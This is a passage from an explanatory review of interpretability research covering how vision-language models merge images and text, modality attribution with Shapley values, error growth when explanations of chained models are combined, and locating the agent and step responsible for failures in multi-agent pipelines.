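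The 68% figure is generous because a token counts as readable if one of five words fits, even if that word describes something elsewhere in the picture. Krojer and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with people's on 1,020 cases and found substantial but imperfect agreement. A readable token also doesn't show that the model uses what the words describe. Still, much of the apparent loss at the adapter comes from comparing its outputs with the wrong vectors.

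Other evidence counts against a general loss. CLIP's spider neuron and Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature respond to both text and pictures. According to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), researchers have also observed such multimodal neurons in text transformers connected to image encoders.

### Counting words and counting objects

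A model may use different components to count bananas in a list and in a photograph, even if it represents "banana" the same way for the word and the picture. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three vision-language models with five tasks, including counting, arithmetic and recalling facts about famous people and landmarks. Each task had a text version and a picture version, and the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that preserved over 80% of the model's performance on each version.

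The text and picture circuits for the same task overlapped by only 18% on average. This figure is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, corrected for chance. Without the correction, two circuits of 100 components each would overlap by 18% if they shared about 31.

Nikankin and colleagues also divided each circuit according to the part of the prompt it worked on, and swapped the matching parts between the two versions:

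| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| The list or picture | Almost none | Performance fell to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little effect |
| The last token, where the answer appears | 38% | Little effect |

The models process a list and a picture differently, then handle the question and the answer in much the same way, though with largely different components. An explanation of the steps might therefore apply to both versions, but one that names particular attention heads and neurons would not.

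The swaps also make the low overlap harder to interpret. If the question-reading part of the picture circuit also works when swapped into the text circuit, the text task has more than one sufficient circuit. Some of the difference between the two circuits may therefore come from which components the search ranked highest, rather than which ones the model needs.

The models were usually less accurate on the picture versions than on the text versions. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that visual vectors become similar to text too late, after the model has processed later tokens using them. They copied the visual vectors from later layers into earlier ones and reran the rest of the model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The same treatment usually helped less on text prompts,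 so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

### How much of the answer came from the picture?

A user may only want to know whether a model used the picture or answered from the question alone. A model that has learned that "two" is the most common answer to "How many...?" can often be right without using the picture. Researchers can remove the picture and measure the drop in accuracy, but this misses cases in which the model used the picture and still got the answer wrong.

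Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, use Shapley values instead. They treat every text token and image patch as a player, and the method works whether or not the model's answer is correct. They then ignore the signs and add up the values for each modality:

text share = Σ|text values| / (Σ|text values| + Σ|image values|)

A model's text share measures how much it relies on the text, and the image accounts for the rest. When the task was to judge whether a caption matched a photograph, CLIP's text share was about 50% for matching pairs. LXMERT, an older vision-language model, had a text share of 35.5% for matching pairs but 62.8% for mismatched ones, so no single figure describes a model's reliance on text.

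The division is ambiguous when the answer depends on both inputs together. Suppose a model's output is 1 if it has both the question and the picture, and 0 otherwise, which is a logical AND. If the question comes first, it adds nothing and the picture adds 1. If the picture comes first, the question adds 1. Each therefore has a Shapley value of one half, although neither can produce half of the answer alone. Very different models can get the same result:

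| How the output depends on the inputs | Question only | Picture only | Both | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Either is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

Removing the picture would eliminate the output in the first row, leave it unchanged in the second and halve it in the third. A separate score for the interaction between text and picture would distinguish these cases. If the output is 0 when both inputs are missing, this score is the output with both inputs minus the sum of the outputs with each alone, which gives 1, −1 and 0 for the three rows.

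The share also depends on how finely a program divides the inputs. Suppose an answer needs every part of a four-token question and every part of a picture. If the picture counts as one player, there are five equal players and the text share is 80%. If the picture counts as 16 patches, the text share is 20%, although the model hasn't changed. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by using similar numbers of patches and text tokens.

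Ignoring the signs also hides when contributions cancel out. If two words have values of 0.4 and −0.4, and the picture has a value of 0.2, the text share is 80% even though the words' values sum to zero. Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs deliberately, to measure how active each modality is rather than which answer it favours. Their shares can help find models that neglect one modality, but they don't explain how a model combined the two.

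### Models trained on pictures from the start

Developers increasingly include vision from the beginning of training instead of joining finished models. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) names Gemini and Llama 4 as examples. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a version in which one model learns from scratch on mixed sequences of image patches and text. The loss is computed only on the text tokens, so training still doesn't require a patch's vector to resemble a word's.

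*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared three adapter models with three of these "native" models. It measured how far the image and text vectors in each layer had moved from their starting arrangement. In the adapter models, the text vectors changed first, while the image vectors stayed close to the encoder's output until later layers. In the native models, the image vectors began to change much earlier, as the text vectors did.

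Zhu and Wu also added noise to the adapter models' activations. LLaVA with a Vicuna language model scored 66.5% on a set of questions about pictures without noise, 53.1% with noise in the early layers, and 46.7% with noise in the late layers. This fits their account that the late layers matter more for combining text and images in such models, but the late range covered about twice as many layers as the early one. The six models also differed in training data and methods, so architecture may not be the only reason the two groups differed.

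*Through the LENS* (2026) found similar variation between models by grouping nearby activations and labelling each group from both image patches and text. Pictures and text merged gradually and late in LLaVA, but early in Qwen3-VL, where the merging did not increase steadily from layer to layer. The finding by Venhoff and colleagues about which layer matters in their small model therefore does not apply to all models.

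Training a model on both text and images doesn't guarantee that it will process them with the same mechanisms. Gemma-3, one of the models Nikankin and colleagues studied, has an image encoder and an adapter, but its language model learned from both images and text from the start. It still developed largely separate circuits for the two.

Native models, which are trained on text and images together from the start, may also be harder to study with existing tools. Venhoff and colleagues could use text dictionaries because their language model had never changed, but a native model has no earlier text-only version to compare it with. Training on images may also affect how a model handles text-only prompts. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* describes representations that vision training introduces or strengthens and that the model then uses to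 reason about text alone.

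## Can explanations of chained models be combined?

In many pipelines, the models pass on finished outputs instead of internal vectors. Suppose a user of an image service types "a dog at the seaside". A language model rewrites the prompt as "a golden retriever on a sandy beach at sunset", and an image generator draws a picture from the longer prompt. The user wonders why the dog is a golden retriever.

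A chained explanation combines separate explanations of the two models. For example, the generator drew a golden retriever because its prompt mentioned one, and the rewriter mentioned one because of the word "seaside". An end-to-end explanation treats the pipeline as a single system, so a researcher changes the user's words, runs both models and looks at the picture. If the models belong to different companies, the service may have to rely on the chained explanation. The two explanations should agree, but small errors in explaining each model can make the chained explanation badly wrong.

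### Multiplying slopes

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, study this problem using local linear explanations, which describe how a model responds to small changes around one particular input. A researcher changes the input z at random within a small radius, runs the model g each time, and looks for the weights W that make this approximation as accurate as possible:

g(z + change) ≈ g(z) + W × change

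Each weight is a slope, the amount by which one output changes per unit of change in one input. A popular method called LIME explains models with weights like these.

The chain rule from calculus combines the slopes of successive models. Suppose a program scores how warm the colours in a text or picture are. If one more unit of warmth in the user's request adds 2 units to the rewritten prompt, and each unit in the prompt adds 3 to the picture, then one more unit in the request adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the picture. If several models feed into the last one, the products for the separate routes are added together. If the last model also receives the user's original request, the sum includes another term for that direct route.

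When the user's input also reaches the generator directly, a chained explanation can show a dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose the generator receives a number x from the user and a number z from the rewriter, and the rewriter copies the user's number, so z = x. If the generator computes y = x − z, then y is always 0. The chain rule gives the correct slope of 0, because the direct route contributes 1 and the route through the rewriter contributes −1 × 1. But if the rewriter's company estimates its model's slope as 0.9 instead of 1, the chained explanation gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The service would then tell the user that x affects the result, even though running the whole pipeline would give 0 for every x.

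Text causes a different problem, because it changes in jumps. Suppose the rewriter adds "at sunset" whenever the request's warmth score is above 0.5, and this request scores 0.49. Count the output as 1 if the phrase appears and 0 if it doesn't. The best-fitting slope then depends on the radius:

| Radius of the changes | Best-fitting slope |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 14.4 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 |

With the smallest radius, no change reaches the threshold, so the slope is zero. The chain rule then multiplies everything downstream by zero, so the user's request seems to have no influence on the light in the picture. But raising the score by just 0.02 would have added the sunset, and none of the three slopes describes such a jump well.

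### How errors build up

Even without jumps, companies can rarely calculate slopes exactly, so they have to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chain in which every model passes on its input unchanged, so the true explanation gives all parts of the input equal weight. If each company's estimate is 10% too high for one part and 10% too low for another, then after five models the chained explanation gives the first part 1.1⁵ / 0.9⁵ ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the second. Random errors would partly cancel, but the gap would still tend to grow with the length of the chain.

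Their theorem puts a limit on the average squared error of a chained explanation after d stages:

final error ≤ K^(d − 1) × first error + A × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(d − 2))

The first error is the error in the explanation of the first model in the chain. The growth constant, K, is the square of the largest factor by which any stage can amplify a small change, plus a term for the errors in the companies' estimates. The added constant, A, is that error term multiplied by the largest possible squared size of the true explanation.

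The theorem assumes that:

- the models form a single line, with each one feeding only the next;
- the models respond smoothly to small changes;
- the errors in the estimates are random, average zero, have the same variance and are independent of anything upstream;
- the true explanations never exceed a fixed size;
- the inputs to each stage average zero.

It also gives every stage the same number of outputs, but only to simplify the formula.

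If the first error and A are both 0.01, five stages with a growth constant of 2 give a limit of 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.31. With a growth constant of 0.5, the limit is about 0.019.

| Growth constant | 2 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 10.2 |

The limit therefore grows exponentially only if K is above 1. These are squared errors, so an increase from 0.01 to 0.31 means the typical error rises from 0.1 to about 0.56.

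A small error can still ruin an explanation if the true slope is also small. Suppose each of five stages halves any change in its input, so the true slope of the whole chain is 1/32, or about 0.031. If each company's estimate is typically off by 0.1, the chained estimate is typically off by only 0.015, but that is nearly half the true value. If each stage doubles changes instead, the typical error is about 3.6, which is only 11% of the true slope of 32.

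The theorem gives an upper bound, and the actual error may be much lower. Hopkins and colleagues show that some chains reach the bound, namely those in which every stage scales all its inputs equally. In a real pipeline, nobody is likely to know K or A. The errors may also not be independent, for example if every company uses the same flawed method.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that if the law requires explanations, policymakers must either limit how deep or wide such chains become or demand more accurate explanations from upstream companies as the chains grow. The second option could take much more computation. To bring the limit of 0.31 back down to 0.01, the first error and A would both have to be about 31 times smaller. If the variance of an estimate falls in proportion to the number of runs, each company would need about 31 times as many runs, and a LIME explanation can already take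 hundreds or thousands.

### Following the wrong advice

The theorem covers only models linked in a single chain, so Hopkins and colleagues used simulations to study trees of small neural networks, in which several models fed into each later one and every model also received the original input. The data were artificial, with 12 numbers for each imaginary person. For 100 inputs in each of 50 trials, they computed one LIME explanation with access to the whole tree and another by combining the explanations of its parts.

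The two explanations agreed less as the tree became deeper or wider. The average squared difference between them also grew, except on the inputs where they already agreed best, where it was tiny and seemed to shrink slightly.

The researchers also measured how far someone, such as a rejected job applicant, would have to follow the changes each explanation suggested to get a different outcome. Following the chained explanations consistently took more effort. To see why, suppose the border between rejection and acceptance is straight and the most direct route to acceptance is one unit long. A route with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the direct one is then 1.25 units long, and one with a similarity of 0.5 is 2 units long.

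This is good evidence that the problem can occur outside the conditions of the theorem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in commercial systems. The end-to-end explanations were also LIME estimates, based on only 50 or 100 samples each, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in these estimates. The researchers acknowledge that their training conditions weren't necessarily realistic, and say they could even have used networks with random weights.

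### Dividing credit backwards through a series

Other ways of combining explanations avoid some of these errors. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) introduced G-DeepSHAP, which builds on Deep SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed Deep SHAP for combining explanations of the parts of a single network. G-DeepSHAP compares the actual case with a baseline case and divides up the difference in the result, rather than measuring slopes.

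Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score 0.30 higher than the baseline applicant's. Of this, 0.20 comes from the applicant's credit score and 0.10 from their income. The credit score is itself the output of another company's model and is 50 points above the baseline, with 40 points due to a clean payment record and 10 due to the age of the applicant's oldest account. The method divides the 0.20 in the same proportions:

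- The payment record gets 0.20 × 40/50 = 0.16.
- The age of the account gets 0.20 × 10/50 = 0.04.

With the 0.10 for income, the contributions still add up to 0.30, and the same is true at every stage, however many models there are. Requiring the contributions to add up also prevents the false dependence in the example of y = x − z. If x rises from 0 to 1, z also rises by 1, and the rewriter's company has to account for all of that rise, so a report that explains only 0.9 of it would fail the check.

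The companies can keep their models private. The bank tells the credit company how much of the result came from the credit score, and the credit company returns contributions for its own inputs. But they must agree on which applicants to use as baselines. For example, comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population makes his age and sex look important in a model that predicts deaths. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared such a man with other older men, his sex stopped mattering and physical activity mattered much more. If the bank and the credit company used different baselines, their contributions couldn't be properly combined.

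Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested G-DeepSHAP on a simulated bank whose model used a fraud score and a credit score from two other models. Explaining the bank's model alone showed only that the two scores were important. Explaining the whole chain showed which inputs affected those scores, such as the number of months since an applicant's oldest credit account opened. In tests that removed the five most important inputs, G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods with access to the whole series of models, and it was several orders of magnitude faster.

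Contributions that add up correctly can still be wrong. Suppose an applicant's income raises their credit score by 40 points, their debts lower it by 40, and each point adds 0.004 to the output of the bank's model. The Shapley values for the whole system would be 0.16 for income and −0.16 for debts. But the two effects cancel, leaving the credit score unchanged, so the published rule gives both zero and the applicant wouldn't learn that paying off debts would help. G-DeepSHAP averages over many baselines, so exact cancellation should be rare for a score with many possible values, but it could be common for a model with only a few possible outputs.

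*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) traces the bias in DeepLIFT, on which G-DeepSHAP builds, to its use of the chain rule and local approximations. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that G-DeepSHAP may suit debugging better than high-stakes decisions. They tested it on medical and financial records, gene activity and small images. Using it on the prompt rewriter would require a way to express a change of wording as numbers that add up.

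### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Companies increasingly build pipelines from agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web browsers and act in several steps. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods fall short for these pipelines because researchers developed them mainly for single models that don't change. In a system of agents, one decision affects the next, and an agent's behaviour depends on everything that has happened so far. Most research has therefore focused on the simpler problem of identifying which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step, when a team of agents fails.

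*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. The paper calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several such mistakes, only the earliest counts as decisive.

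Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15–30% of their answers. The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same task in three ways. These averages cover both hand-built and automatically generated teams, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question:

| How GPT-4o read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
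| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| By repeatedly choosing one half | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the agent, but barely better than chance at naming the step. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right step less often than random guessing would. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Even so, the methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures across all runs of the hand-built system, which could help a developer decide what to fix first.

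Naming the agent is also easier than it sounds, because an agent usually acts many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for naming the right agent. If one agent were responsible for half of all failures, a method that always named that agent would score 50%.

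Newer methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps, with a filter that removes irrelevant details from the log. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, and a smaller system looks for unusual changes from step to step. It reports better results on Who&When than earlier methods based on language models, and much greater efficiency.

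Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the original mistake from its consequences. Their program works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating the same failed attempt. A language model then chooses, from up to four candidate steps, the one whose correction seems most likely to have prevented the failure. This improved on the best earlier results for identifying the step where the original mistake occurred by 3.45 percentage points on hand-built teams and 4.40 on generated ones. But nobody reruns the task with the correction to check whether it would have prevented the failure.

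The right answer also depends partly on how researchers assign responsibility. Suppose a user asks for three dogs, the prompt rewriter writes "two dogs", and a checking agent approves the picture. Under the rule in Who&When, the rewriter made the decisive mistake because its mistake came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checker, whose job was to catch such mistakes while the system could still recover. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several responsible steps in one run. Scores from datasets with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

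### What the log leaves out

The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in the dataset impossible to attribute reliably. Without a record of the rewriter's instructions, a developer can't tell whether the rewriter dropped a request for three dogs or never received it.

The TraceElephant dataset contains complete records of 220 failed runs. An AI agent that searched these records named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its scores fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs caused most of the drop in the step score, lowering it to 19%.

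Even complete records of one system may not include connections further up the chain, which Hopkins and colleagues call hidden interactions. A company usually knows which models and datasets it uses directly, but it may not know where those came from. Suppose two checking agents each miss 10% of a generator's mistakes. If their errors are independent, they will both miss 1% of the mistakes. If they run on the same underlying model, they could both miss as many as 10%. Separate explanations of the two checkers would look like independent confirmation.

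Logs would also be much harder to read if agents exchanged vectors instead of words. A token from the larger gpt-oss model's vocabulary can carry at most about 17.6 bits of information, while one vector from its residual stream, stored at 16 bits per number, takes up 46,080 bits. Agents could therefore pass on far more information at each step, but developers would need a tool to translate the vectors before they could look for a mistake. Researchers who study the vectors between an image encoder and a language model have the same problem.

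### When the models exchange readable text

Readable text between models can make a pipeline easier to inspect than one large model. In the image service, the generator receives nothing from the user except the rewritten prompt. If that prompt and the starting noise stay the same, the generator draws the same picture whatever the user typed. The user's request can therefore affect the picture only through text that anyone can read. In a single model, the request can also affect the output in ways that don't pass through the chain of thought.

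The question about the golden retriever then splits into two that a researcher can test separately. The researcher can test what the phrase "golden retriever" does by replacing it with "dog" in the rewritten prompt and generating new pictures. This is similar to activation patching, but the replacement is an ordinary prompt, so it is less likely to put the generator into a state it never normally reaches. The researcher can test what "seaside" does by changing it to "park" in the rewriter's input and counting how often the rewriter still mentions a golden retriever.

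Suppose the results are as follows:

| Test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "seaside" with "park" in the request | "Golden retriever" in 60% of prompts | "Golden retriever" in 25% of prompts |
| Replace "golden retriever" with "dog" in the prompt | Golden retriever in 90% of pictures | Golden retriever in 20% of pictures |

The first change lowers the rate by 35 percentage points and the second by 70. Multiplying them gives a chained estimate of 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, so changing "seaside" to "park" should lower the share of pictures with golden retrievers by about 25 percentage points. This avoids the problem of zero slopes because the rewriter's probabilities, unlike its words, can change gradually.

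The estimate is correct only if no other change in the prompt affects the breed. If the rewriter also adds "on a lead beside its elderly owner" when asked for a park, the generator may draw more small dogs because of that phrase. Running the whole pipeline would reveal the discrepancy, and the recorded prompts would help the researcher find its source.

Readable text is less useful for working backwards from an output to its input. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that different inputs can lead to the same output, so an output may not have a unique source. "A golden retriever on a sandy beach" could come from a request for a seaside dog or for that exact breed, so the service has to keep the original request as well. A readable record can also be hard to understand. In the results on failed runs, the best method without reruns named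 the wrong step about 70% of the time, even with complete records in ordinary language.

### Replaying a run with one change

TraceElephant includes the software needed to rerun each task. Chen, Wang and colleagues used it to test possible explanations by changing a suspicious step and letting the agents continue from there. Reruns raised accuracy at identifying the responsible step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7%. When the method didn't have the correct answer to the original task, step accuracy rose less, from 26.1% to 27.6%.

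A single successful rerun is weak evidence that a correction worked, because agents don't behave the same way every time. A developer should rerun the task several times both with and without the correction. Suppose a team fails, and the developer reruns the task from step 12, 20 times with that step corrected and 20 times without the correction. If the team succeeds 15 times with the correction and 14 times without it, the original failure was probably bad luck.

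A failed rerun doesn't prove that the step was harmless either. The definition in Who&When assumes that the agents act correctly once the decisive mistake is fixed. In a real rerun, they may make another mistake that is enough to cause the failure by itself. Redundant components create the same problem for ablation. To detect this, the developer would have to correct several steps together. A run of 100 steps has 4,950 possible pairs, so it helps to first identify the steps most likely to be at fault.

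When a rerun does work, it shows which stage was responsible and what would have changed the result. For example, it could show that the rewriter added the golden retriever because the user wrote "seaside". Explaining why the rewriter connects the two would still require looking inside that model.
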